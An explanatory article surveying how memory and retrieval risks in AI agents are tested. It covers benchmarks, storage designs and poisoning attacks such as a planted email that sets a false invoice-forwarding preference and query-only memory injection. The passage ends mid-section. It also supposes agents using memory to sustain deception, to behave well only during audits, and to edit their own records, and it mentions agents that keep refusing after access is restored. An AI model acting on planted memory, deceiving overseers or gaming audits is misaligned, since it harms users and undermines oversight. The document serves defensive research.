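# How memory and retrieval risks in AI agents are tested, and which standards are missing

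## What are memory and retrieval in an AI agent, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, such as reading email, editing files or sending payments. Many agents also keep information from one task to the next. The software around the model saves records of what a user prefers, what a web page contained or how an earlier task went, and later adds some of them to the model's input. Engineers call the stored records "memory" and the process of selecting them "retrieval". Memory lets an agent work on a project for weeks without starting over, but it also lets a false, outdated or confidential item influence the work long after it was saved, often when nobody remembers where it came from.

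### Why a model needs stored memory

A language model can draw only on what training stored in its parameters and on its context window, the limited span of text it can process at once. Each session (one continuous task or conversation) starts with a fresh window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a debugging assistant that has no memory, so it re-reads the same project files every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

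In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) doubted that a larger window would be enough, because reprocessing an agent's whole history at every step wastes computation, an agent may eventually run for decades, and the models of the time did worse as their inputs grew longer. The performance problem depends on the model and may weaken, though Du also notes that models recall material from the middle of a long input less reliably than material at either end. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a window of any size holds its contents only while the session lasts. Nothing carries over unless some software saves it. Long-term memory is whatever an agent system keeps after a session ends and can use in later ones.

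Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is an older technique that resembles agent memory from the outside. The system searches a document collection, such as a company's manuals, and the model uses the retrieved passages to answer. In the classical form, the model only reads the collection, and someone else maintains it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent-driven retrieval, describes such a system as rebuilding its picture of the world from scratch with every query. Agent memory, by contrast, takes in information produced by the agent's own actions and surroundings. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction but acknowledges that it has blurred, because both kinds of system run on the same search indexes and researchers from both camps claim some of the same software.

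An agent's memory differs from a fixed collection in who can write to it, which matters for security. An attacker has to get a document into a fixed collection to corrupt it, but may only need to show an agent something that the agent then saves to memory itself. A poisoning test on a fixed collection therefore leaves out the agent's writing step, when memory is most exposed.

### One false email, followed through six phases

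The running example comes from *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory. An email contains a false statement that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might act on it and leak one invoice, while an agent with memory might store it as a preference and forward every invoice from then on. Lin and colleagues divide the life of a stored item into six phases, and the false preference can pass through all of them.

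In the *write* phase, the agent opens the email during an ordinary task, such as summarizing the inbox. When the session ends, the memory software turns the session record into one or more entries, one of which reads, "User wants outgoing invoices forwarded to this address." Unless the software checks the source before saving the entry, it stores a stranger's sentence as the user's preference.

During the *store* phase, software indexes the entry, merges it with similar entries, shortens it and may eventually discard it. The wording can also become more confident. Lin and colleagues describe a test called PASB in which a user makes a claim in one session and the agent faces a related question in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and when the experimenters edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. If the software merged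 an invoice instruction with three real bookkeeping preferences, the instruction would look like part of a settled policy. If the merged version also omitted the sender's name, it would lose its provenance, the record of where an item came from and what it derives from.

Three weeks later the user asks the agent to bill a client. In the *retrieve* phase, a search for entries about invoices finds the false preference, and the software places it in the context window next to the request. In the *execute* phase, the model plans its actions with both in view. It may ignore the preference, or it may bill the client and send the attacker a copy, since nothing in the window marks the preference as hostile. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which a prominent enough memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what inputs.

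The *share* phase begins when the entry leaves its original setting. A colleague's agent may read it from the same company store, or the first agent may pass the instruction on in a message. Something similar can happen within a single agent's memory when the agent forwards an invoice and records that it did so, because the new entry looks like a precedent.

The *forget* phase begins when the user eventually notices the preference and deletes it. The visible entry disappears, but a weekly summary and the agent's notes on invoices it has already sent may still mention the forwarding rule. Restoring the whole memory to an earlier snapshot would remove those traces, but it would also delete three weeks of legitimate entries and would not recall any sent emails.

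### What a storage design does to an item

Whether the false preference survives depends a good deal on how the agent's memory is stored. The simplest design keeps plain text that anyone can open and read, either as notes or as a running summary that goes back into the context window each time. Because space is limited, systems compress older text, and each compression drops rare details. Du calls this summarisation drift and gives an example. An agent handles 50 interactions a day, and after a week its 350 turns have been through at least three rounds of summarising. An instruction from the first day never to call the production database directly may survive the first round but be lost by the third. The example is illustrative and Du gives no measured rate, but this kind of loss can happen without an attacker.

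Other designs process each item further. The table compares plain text with four open-source systems in the configurations that Yang and colleagues tested.

| Design | What the system writes | What a later session receives |
|---|---|---|
| Text files | Notes or a running summary | The text itself, or its latest summary |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | Short facts that a language model pulls out of the session's messages | Up to 20 facts from a combined search by meaning, keyword and named entity |
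| Linked notes (A-MEM) | One note per session, with generated labels and links; later sessions can revise old notes | Up to five notes, counting linked neighbours |
| Graph (Graphiti) | The full episode, plus the people, things and relations that a model finds in it | Up to ten statements of relations, without the episode text |
| Layered memory (Letta) | Conversation history, an archive and a small core block | The core block every time, plus up to five results from each search |

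A system that extracts facts can lose the invoice instruction at the first step, because the extracting model may not classify it as a fact. It can also help the attacker by reducing a rambling email to one clear sentence with no record of the sender. Linked notes keep more of the surrounding text, which preserves both evidence and planted instructions. In layered memory, an item's effect depends largely on whether it is promoted to the core block, because items there appear in every later session, whatever the topic.

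Reading the database is not enough to determine what the model will see. In one banking run on Graphiti, Yang and colleagues found the planted text word for word in the stored episode, but not in the statements that the search returned. In Memora, which links short facts to the episodes behind them, they found that the search returned a harmless fact, but the link brought in the original episode, including the planted instruction. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same system if one inspected the store and the other inspected the model's input.

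Some designs store memory in the model's own parameters or internal states. Du says such memories are hard to audit and delete, since it is unclear, for example, where in the weights to look for a user's birthday, and gives this as a reason why most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect.

### How memory fails

Much can go wrong without an attacker. A memory may be out of date, as in Du's example of an assistant that sends a birthday card to the user's former partner at an old address. Or it may be accurate but misapplied. DeChant imagines a household robot that watches its owner fetch sugar from the flat next door but misses that the owner had asked permission. Later, when someone asks it to bake, it walks into the neighbour's kitchen. False lessons can also persist. If an agent wrongly concludes that a certain software call always fails, it will stop making the call and, as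 Du observes, never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Poisoning is deliberately planting content in a memory or document store to mislead the agent later. Lin and colleagues list attacks that need write access to the store, attacks that need only a conversation with the agent, and attacks that need only control of a web page the agent will visit. A threat model states which of these a test assumes, along with what the attacker knows and wants. A success rate means little without a threat model, because poisoning is much easier for an attacker who can already edit the store.

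Memory can also expose true information to the wrong principal, the security term for a user, agent or organisation whose access rights a system must respect. If a service pools many users' memories and searches them by similarity alone, one customer's question can retrieve another customer's records, even when nobody is trying to steal them. Permissions also change over time. A collaborator who leaves a project should lose access to what the agent stored about the project, but Lin and colleagues describe agents that keep acting under the old policy. They also describe the opposite error, in which a collaborator regains access but the agent keeps refusing because it remembers refusing before.

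Deletion fails when information stays recoverable after the system reports it deleted. Material derived from a single item can remain in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent drew from it, shared stores and audit records. This deletion residue is hard to find because the system has reworked the item into other forms, which is also what makes memory useful.

The loss of legitimate memories is the easiest failure to overlook. A filter strict enough to reject every planted preference will probably reject some real ones. Du notes that in layered systems, moving the wrong record out of reach produces no error message, only a slightly worse answer. Thorough deletion can also remove useful memories. Lin and colleagues report on LinEra, a scheme that makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. On ten long conversations, forgetting 1% of the turns erased 73.0%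 of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. Accuracy in answering questions about the conversations, scored out of 100, fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole-session summaries and from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn summaries. The exact figures may not generalise, since they come from ten conversations and one small model, but the direction makes sense because the more sources a summary combines, the more information is lost when one of them is deleted.

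### Why one session cannot show both ends

Lin and colleagues name three properties that distinguish these failures from ordinary bad outputs. The first is persistence, because an agent can retrieve an entry in any number of later sessions. The second is that behaviour depends on the accumulated state of the memory, so several slightly slanted entries can change what an agent does even though each would pass a content check. The third is spread, through shared stores, messages between agents and the new entries that an agent writes after acting on old ones.

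The notation of Yang and colleagues makes the consequence for testing easy to see. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ everything that happened in that session, and $x_t$ the user's request. Then

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t), \qquad c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $U$ stands for whatever the system does when it writes and $c_t$ is the material that retrieval $\rho$ hands to the model before session $t$ begins. Memory after today's session depends on memory after yesterday's, and so on back to the first. The model's input today can therefore carry traces of any earlier session, and no session's own writing reaches the model through retrieval until the next one.

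Suppose a tester gives the agent the invoice email in a single session that starts with an empty memory. The tester can see whether the agent obeys at once and whether the false preference was stored, but not whether the agent forwards a later invoice because of it. The tester could instead put the preference in memory by hand and then ask the agent to bill a client. This would show whether the agent forwards the invoice, but it assumes that the email would have produced that memory entry, which a careful write step might have prevented. Testing both storage and later forwarding requires at least two sessions, with the system's own memory software running between them. It also requires a matched control, the same sequence without the planted email, to check that the agent would not have forwarded the invoice anyway.

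### An early case for studying the problem

DeChant argued in January 2025 that research on the safety of episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events it took part in, should start before the capability became common. His main reason was that developers had not yet settled on one of the many possible ways to build such memory, so safety findings could still lead them to choose safer designs.

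DeChant also listed risks other than poisoning. An agent that deceives its users over a long period has to keep track of what it did and what it told them, and memory lets it do so. It might also retain things its users would rather it forgot, or combine old episodes into plans that nobody foresaw. It might learn the timing or content of safety audits and behave well only for those. As evidence on deception, DeChant cited an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to commit an illegal act in a simulation, deceived about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. This is weak evidence about long-term memory, because a scratchpad for reasoning through a task does not keep a record for months, and DeChant himself called it a crude form of memory.

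He also saw benefits. A faithful record of an agent's actions would help people monitor and explain them. An agent's own history is also among the easier kinds of information to keep from the agent when that is prudent, because it is not on the public internet. He drew four design principles from this: people should be able to interpret memories, users should be able to add and delete them, the format should allow them to be completely separated from the rest of the system, and agents should not be able to edit them.

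DeChant's statement that most AI models had little ability to store and retrieve what they do has dated quickly. The MemoryDojo benchmark alone covers five open-source systems built for this purpose. Several of them don't follow the rule against editing. A-MEM revises old notes as new material arrives, Letta's background process updates the core block, and MemGPT, the research design behind Letta, gives the model a tool for adding to its core memory. There are good practical reasons to allow such changes, since a memory that is never revised fills up with outdated details such as old addresses. But DeChant worried that an agent judged by its own records could improve its results by changing them, and a design that lets a model rewrite its memory makes that possible.

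### Tests, requirements, standards and risk

To make sense of any results, readers need to distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring something. For the invoice case, it would specify the agent, the memory system, the planted email, the later tasks, what counts as forwarding, and the total to count it against. The method produces a number but doesn't define what number would be good enough.

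A requirement states what must hold, such as "The agent must not store a payment or forwarding preference unless the user has confirmed it." It can exist without any agreed way of checking it. Lin and colleagues treat requirements and measurements separately in their proposal for Verifiable Memory Governance, which suggests a measurement for each of its five requirements.

A standard is a document that a recognised body adopts so that different organisations can apply the same terms, requirements or procedures. It may prescribe only a process, such as keeping a list of risks and reviewing it every year. A buyer could use a standard to judge whether an agent's memory is safe enough for a given use only if it included a requirement, a method for evaluating it and a pass mark.

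A test score supplies only part of what is needed to characterise a risk. A full characterisation states how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, under what conditions the estimate holds, and how uncertain it is. Suppose that, in a hypothetical test, 20 of 100 planted emails lead to at least one forwarded invoice. This gives the likelihood of harm once an attack has arrived, but the overall risk is very different for a firm that receives one such email a year than for a firm that receives one a day. The seriousness of the harm depends on what the invoices reveal and how soon somebody notices. The conditions include the model, the memory design, the attacker's access and whether a person approves outgoing mail, and a change in any of them could alter the result. With 100 attempts, the statistical margin is roughly eight percentage points either way, which doesn't include uncertainty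 about whether the test emails resemble those that real attackers would write.

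## How are memory failures measured when nobody attacks the agent?

Papers on new memory systems usually report how well the system remembers. The tester gives the system a long history, asks about something in it and grades the answer. Several benchmarks from 2026 instead test for harm that can occur without an attacker. An agent might send a contract to an old address or repeat a user's hunch as fact.

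### What recall tests ask and how they score it

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about conversations between a user and a chat assistant. The system reads the dated sessions one at a time and sees the question only at the end. The evidence is easy to miss because the simulated user mentions it in passing, for example by bringing up a car purchase while asking for help with car insurance. The relevant sessions sit among unrelated chats, about 115,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the standard version and 1.5 million in a longer one. Yang and colleagues reuse such histories as filler in MemoryDojo.

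The questions test whether a system can find a detail, combine details from several sessions, reason about dates, detect that a fact about the user has changed, and decline to answer when it lacks the information. A language model compares each answer with a reference answer, and its verdicts matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time. If testers can see the system's search results, they can also calculate Recall@k, the share of the relevant evidence that appears among the top k results.

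LoCoMo (Maharana et al., 2024) uses conversations between two invented characters. *AMA* (2026) reports that it has 10 conversations averaging about 16,600 tokens, while *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) reports 50 averaging 9,209 tokens, probably because the two papers describe different versions. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, a judge model scores each answer 0 or 1.

*RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) describes five kinds of question in LoCoMo: single-hop (which need one piece of evidence), multi-hop (which need several), temporal, open-domain and adversarial. Many published scores leave out the adversarial questions. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports that this reduces the set from 1,986 questions to 1,540, more than half of which are single-hop. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) says adversarial questions, which mainly test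 whether a system can tell that a question has no answer, are left out because most of the methods under comparison do not support them. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing search methods, but it removes the questions most relevant to safety, since an agent that invents a user preference missing from its memory may then act on it.

The original LongMemEval results date from August 2024, when Wu and colleagues had people chat with ChatGPT over a few short sessions and then ask it one of 97 questions in a new session. With GPT-4o as its model, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly, while GPT-4o given the full text of the chats answered 91.8% correctly. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on. A second assistant, Coze, often failed to save facts that users had mentioned only indirectly.

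*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) reports newer scores on LongMemEval, repackaged as five histories of about 355,000 tokens each. GPT-5-mini, whose context window could hold a whole history, answered 63.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 32.0% correctly, but its context window holds only 128,000 tokens, so it lost the oldest text.

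This variant is part of MemoryAgentBench, a benchmark that also tests whether an agent can learn a task from examples, understand a long text as a whole, and do selective forgetting. In the selective forgetting test, the agent reads a fact and later a contradictory version of it, and has to answer from the later version. The name is misleading because nothing is deleted. Some questions depend on one such fact and others on a chain of them, such as where a certain person's spouse died. The table compares five systems, with scores in percent.

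| System | Finding passages (average of four tests) | Latest fact, one step | Latest fact, several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, reading the history directly | 74.4 | 78 | 28 |
| HippoRAG-v2, a graph-based search | 65.1 | 54 | 5 |
| MIRIX, a memory agent, with GPT-4.1-mini | 63.0 | 20 | 3 |
| BM25, a keyword search | 60.5 | 48 | 3 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 18 | 2 |

MIRIX found passages almost as well as HippoRAG-v2 but was far worse at using the latest fact. The prompt also told the agents that "newer facts have larger serial numbers", which is help they would rarely get in practice. Much of the difficulty comes from the length of the history. The reasoning model o4-mini answered 80% of the multi-step questions with 6,000 tokens of history but only 14% with 32,000. These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and later models may do considerably better.

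A high score here is not always a good sign either, because the agent scores well by trusting whatever it read last. In each pair of facts, the earlier one is true and the later one is a false rewrite. Trusting the latest information is right when someone changes address, but it would be a mistake with the invoice email in MemoryDojo.

### How a stale address passes one test and fails another

An agent can find the right passage and still do the wrong thing with it. The passage may be out of date, misapplied, or accurate but unsafe to act on, like a password the agent read last week. Recall@k cannot detect these problems because it measures only how much of the wanted evidence a search returned, not what else came back. A search that returns both an old address and the current one scores as well as one that returns only the current address.

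*Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) introduces a benchmark that penalises unwanted results. Its cases test, for example, whether a decision stops influencing the agent but stays available for audit after the user changes it, and whether a user with no stored history gets an empty result.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which an old memory entry led an office assistant to give a wrong answer. The assistant had stored a Houston address with the ZIP code 77210-4967 from earlier correspondence. A later email thread contained a request to confirm the address, along with a corrected ZIP code. The memory software retrieved the stored address, and the assistant replied with the old code despite the correction in the thread.

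The table follows a hypothetical version of this case, changed so that both kinds of test apply. In this version, the correction arrives in an earlier session, and the agent has to post a contract instead of confirming an address.

| Step | What happens | Recall test | Risk test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First write | The agent saves the address, which is correct at the time | Correct, if the agent can later repeat the address | Pass |
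| Update | A second email corrects the ZIP code; the software saves it but leaves the old entry active | Correct, if the agent gives the new code when someone asks for it | Fail, if the tester checks whether the software retired the old entry |
| Retrieval | A search for the address returns both entries | Full marks on Recall@k | Fail, if the tester penalises outdated results |
| Action | The agent enters the old ZIP code in the shipping tool | No score, since the test ends with an answer | Fail, because the tool received the wrong code |

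The system could score perfectly on recall and still send the contract to the wrong address. LongMemEval's questions about changed facts come closest to catching this error, but a direct question about the current ZIP code prompts the model to look for the latest one, while a request to mail a contract does not.

### Scoring five failures by fixed rules

Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, built 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each of five risks:

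- **Stale memory:** the agent acts on an entry that a later update has replaced.
- **Conflicting memories:** two entries disagree, and the agent ignores the episode's rule for choosing between them, such as trusting a particular source.
- **Leakage:** information from another user or project appears where it is not authorised.
- **Revoked memory:** the agent uses an entry after someone has deleted or withdrawn it.
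- **Constraint decay:** the agent receives an instruction such as "do not send", and breaks it after some unrelated turns.

Ordinary code, rather than a language model, determines whether the agent passed, so scoring the same record again gives the same result. Text checks search the reply for particular strings. Tool checks compare the agent's tool calls and their inputs with the expected ones. Memory checks track which entries the agent used, whether they were still valid and who they belonged to. Constraint checks record whether a rule was in force when the agent acted.

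The table gives the number of episodes that each model passed, out of 24.

| Model | Stale | Conflict | Leakage | Revoked | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | 14 | 1 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19 | 18 | 3 | 19 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 20 | 9 | 18 | 22 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 18 | 19 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15 | 18 | 6 | 17 | 22 |

Leakage was the hardest category for every model. The abstract makes the problem look milder, citing a model that averages 78% and leaks data in 4% of episodes. In the results, 4% is the share of leakage episodes that the smallest model passed. Its 78% average is also much higher than the 59% of episodes it passed outright, probably because Jiang and colleagues score each episode by the share of its checks that the agent passes.

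Some of the leakage failures may not be leaks, because by default an agent that refuses to act fails the episode, even when acting would reveal someone else's data. The online release from Jiang and colleagues includes a second set of scores that counts such refusals as passes. Fixed scoring rules can also repeat the same error. Twenty episodes originally required an answer in a format that none of the models produced in full, and correcting this changed 39 of the 600 scores.

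With 24 episodes per risk, most differences between models could be chance. Even the gap between 1 and 10 leakage passes is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The models are also small enough to run on a home computer, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that companies sell. MemRiskBench's method is more useful than its results, because it scores each failure separately and bases the score on what the agent did.

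Jiang and colleagues describe a sixth risk, summary contamination, in which a summary turns noisy, false or malicious material into a clean-looking entry that influences later behaviour. They put episodes for it in a separate track, outside the main score, and say that scoring them would require a language model alongside the fixed rules. String matching can check a ZIP code, but it cannot easily determine whether a paraphrase has dropped a warning.

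*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests whether a memory records how much authority its source had. On 70 held-out test pairs, attacks succeeded 10 times when the memories had no authority labels and never when a model had added them. The agent completed its task in 20 of the 70 pairs with or without the labels.

### What ordinary use adds over time

The scripts in MemRiskBench set up the situations in which memory fails. Al-Tawaha and colleagues asked whether such situations also arise unscripted, during an agent's ordinary work. In one example, an assistant at a medical practice stores notes on a diabetic patient over several months. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the first patient's details in its reply.

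Testing whether memory causes violations requires a no-memory baseline, meaning the same model with the same request but nothing from earlier sessions. Al-Tawaha and colleagues call their version of this matched control NullMemory. The baseline is needed because violations can increase over time for other reasons. When researchers ran an email assistant through an Enron employee's mailbox from 2000 and 2001, violations rose for the agent with memory, but they also rose for an agent without it, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

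They also kept the test requests fixed. They filled a memory with the first 200 interactions, put 40 requests to the agent without saving anything from them, then did the same with 400 interactions, and so on. A violation counts as memory-induced only if a judge model considers the response with memory unsafe, considers the response without memory safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something that the software retrieved. The rate for a memory design $a$ after $\ell$ interactions is

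$$q_a(\ell) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{T}} U_a(x,\ell),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the fixed set of requests and $U_a(x,\ell)$ is 1 if request $x$ produces a memory-induced violation and 0 otherwise.

They tested eight memory designs on the Enron emails and on two synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one from the medical practice and one from a university registrar. Rates generally rose as the memory filled. In the synthetic streams, they reached roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that keep material for a long time and search it broadly, but stayed at about 0.1 to 0.2 for a design that favours recent material. Enron rates were lower but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the interactions reduced the effect for some designs but did not remove it, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order. Designs that often retrieve summaries also tended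 to do worse than those that retrieve the original text, because a summary can merge details from separate contexts.

These rates do not measure how often deployed assistants fail. The harder of the two request sets came from cases in which at least one design had already failed in a pilot. The judge was also too strict. In an audit of 855 pairs of responses, it caught all 81 memory-induced violations that a human annotator found, but it flagged another 80 that the annotator considered safe.

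Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these false alarms raise the whole curve evenly and so cannot explain its slope. That is plausible for the most common error, in which the judge objected to routine office work. It is less convincing when the judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's, because a fuller memory contains more data that the judge could confuse.

A second experiment replaced the judge with a search for leaked credentials. The researchers placed unique fake credentials in the files of two tool-using agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and gave the agents 20 software tasks after adding up to 20,000 tokens of harmless, unrelated developer notes to memory. They searched the agents' replies, files and tool logs for the credentials. Exposure increased with the length of memory in all seven combinations of model and platform. With only 20 tasks, the counts are small. GPT-5.4's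 exposure rate reached 0.10 on OpenClaw, or two tasks, and 0.30 on SecLaw, or six tasks.

A memory-induced violation requires a harmful item among the retrieved material, so software can look for one before the model writes anything. The researchers built a monitor that predicts violations by comparing the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical data and 98.4% in the registrar data. However, its F1 scores of 0.692 and 0.573 imply that roughly 46% and 60% of its alarms were false (F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct).

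Even those figures depend on the judge's labels being right. In the audit, the human annotator agreed with 62% of the judge's "memory-induced" labels in the medical data and 29% in the registrar data. The monitor could still help decide which requests to check again, but blocking every request it flags would stop a lot of legitimate work.

### Starting with a contaminated memory

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a memory that already contains mistakes. A language model wrote the misleading entries, and another model and human annotators checked them. The benchmark therefore tests how agents behave with contaminated memory, but does not measure how often such errors arise naturally.

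The question-and-answer scenario has 108 cases covering 36 types of risk in seven areas, including healthcare, finance and privacy. A typical misleading entry is mostly accurate but omits a warning, as in a note that a medicine relieves headaches with no mention of who should avoid it. The workflow scenario has 83 cases covering eight types of risk in 20 simulated tool environments. Its memory contains records of past jobs that seemed to go well but included a mistake, such as sharing a document without checking the recipient.

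Each case has three rounds of related requests. After each round, the software adds the agent's response to memory, where it can influence the next response. In a second version, a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about cautious answers. Xie and colleagues call their measure the attack success rate, but it is the share of responses in a round that a judge model considers misled.

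Averaged over nine models, the rate in the question-and-answer scenario was 76%, 78% and 75% across the three rounds without a biased user, and 76%, 84% and 86% with one. In the workflow scenario, the rate rose from 76% to 84% without a biased user and from 75% to 90% with one.

Xie and colleagues ran the question-and-answer requests on three models with and without memory. The results without memory suggest that memory does not steadily corrupt the agents. The table shows the percentage of misled responses in rounds 1, 2 and 3, without the biased user.

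| Model | No memory | With the mixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5, 71.7, 66.7 | 85.2, 91.7, 89.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6, 61.1, 64.8 | 84.2, 80.5, 79.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27.3, 32.3, 21.2 | 67.0, 55.0, 55.0 |

Memory made all three models worse in every round, but the gap was largest in round 1, before the agent had added anything of its own to its memory. Both Qwen models also did worse in later rounds without any memory, so the later requests are probably harder. There is good evidence that the initial contamination causes harm, but weaker evidence that the agents' own saved answers make performance steadily worse, and that evidence comes mainly from the version with the biased user.

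In the workflow scenario, memory made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B was misled in 78.3%, 83.1% and 89.2% of cases without memory, and in 77.1%, 86.9% and 89.2% with it. Without the no-memory results for comparison, a reader would probably blame memory for failures that the tasks themselves cause.

Xie and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for correcting memory entries and, in the question-and-answer scenario, web search. In that scenario, Gemini-2.5-Pro's round 1 rate fell from 67% to 19% with both tools, compared with 46% with safety guidelines in the prompt alone. The test doesn't separate the effect of editing memory from that of searching the web.

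### When a user's claim becomes a stored fact

An agent can also write the misleading entry itself. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that it is never right to discard belongings and recommends a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

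Mao and colleagues built PASB, the test of stored claims that Lin and colleagues describe. In each of its 1,600 tasks, the user makes a claim over five turns, and the agent then answers three neutral questions in a new chat, where it has only the notes it chose to save. Mao and colleagues varied how settled the claim sounded, from a passing opinion to a procedure for future tasks, and tested 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

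In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had given it. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. A saved claim raised the failure rate by about 20 percentage points even when the new questions were about a different subject.

The difference between 68.1% and 35.6% probably overstates the effect of saving. The agents chose what to save, and an agent that finds a claim convincing may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. Mao and colleagues got better evidence by editing the stored notes. With the model MiniMax-M3, failures on questions in the same subject area then fell from 36.3% to 30.3% on Hermes-Agent and from 37.9% to 31.6% on OpenClaw. These drops were small, but MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of its runs, so there were few notes to fix.

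Newer models failed much less often. On Hermes-Agent, GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6-Sol in 15.2%, although a saved note still more than doubled the newer models' failure rate. Failure rates also depended on the framework. GLM-5.1 failed in 69.6% of runs on Hermes-Agent and 20.7% on OpenClaw, so a result for a model alone is weak evidence about the product built on it.

Scoring how firmly a note states something is difficult. PASB's judge model rates answers from 1 to 5, and a 3 counts as a failure. On a human-labelled sample, 88% of its scores were within one point of the human's, but one point can turn a pass into a failure. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports the same difficulty with compressed memories. A human and a judge model disagreed about 7 of 50 stored memories, mostly about how firmly a memory stated a claim. One of the seven was a terse list that recorded a patient's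 blood pressure as "~150/95 (home readings, uncalibrated)". The list kept the caveat in a few words, so compression does not have to make a claim sound more certain.

### Accurate memories that should not affect the answer

Half of PASB's underlying cases come from *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark that gives the model prewritten memories and tests whether it uses them appropriately. Each case puts 4 to 16 facts about a user in the model's instructions, then presents a request. In 200 cases, the model should ignore a fact from one part of the user's life when answering a request about another. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user on a question that has an objective answer.

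Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that repeatedly altered memories and requests to find combinations that made models fail, then tested the most effective combinations on models not used in the search. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for facts from an unrelated area and 97% for stored beliefs. These figures measure how models handle difficult cases, not how often users encounter the problem. The tests covered chat assistants rather than agents with tools, so a failure means a distorted answer, not a wrong action.

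A model could avoid both failures by ignoring its memory, so PersistBench includes 100 cases in which the model needs the stored facts to answer well. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on these cases, while GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on the other 400. Across the models, performance on the two groups was only weakly related.

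## How often do poisoned memories and documents succeed, and in what test conditions?

MemEvoBench starts with misleading entries already in memory, whereas in poisoning tests an attacker has to get them there. Most of these tests measure an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Published rates range from 0% to nearly 100%, and the same attack can have a rate near either extreme, depending on what else is in the memory and which attempts the testers count.

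### From document collections to agent memory

*PoisonedRAG* (February 2024) measured poisoning in a fixed document collection. The attacker could add texts to a question-answering system's database and tried to make the system give a specific wrong answer to a specific question. With five planted texts per target question in a database of millions of texts, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

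Five planted texts compete with only a few others, even in a collection of millions, because a search passes only a few texts to the model. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among those the search returns. By that account, five planted texts could succeed when the search returns five texts but fail when it returns twenty, ten of which contain the correct answer.

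*AgentPoison* (July 2024) extended the idea to agents. Its attacker writes records directly into an agent's long-term memory or knowledge base, and the records take effect when a later request contains a chosen trigger. The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, which answers questions about health records. On each agent, average success exceeded 80% with fewer than 0.1% of the records poisoned, and performance on ordinary requests barely changed. However, *SMSR* (2026), a paper about defences, reports 62.6% end-to-end success for AgentPoison, probably because the two figures count different stages of the attack.

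*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, March 2025) drops the assumption that the attacker can write directly to the memory store. In its attack, MINJA, the attacker uses only ordinary queries to lead the agent to produce and save misleading records, such as ones that answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. The attack relies on a memory that all users share, so that one user's records can influence the agent's answers to another.

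Dong and colleagues report that 98.2% of attack queries produced the misleading reasoning they wanted the agent to save, and that 76.8% of the victim's later queries produced the attacker's result. For each target, the testers submitted 10 or 15 attack queries, each in several versions, and then asked the victim's queries, usually 30. The 76.8% figure therefore already reflects any attack queries that failed, and multiplying the two rates would count those failures twice. The 76.8% is an average over six settings, with rates from 57.0% for a GPT-4 agent using the hospital database MIMIC-III to 98.9% for a GPT-4o shopping agent.

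### What later attackers could reach

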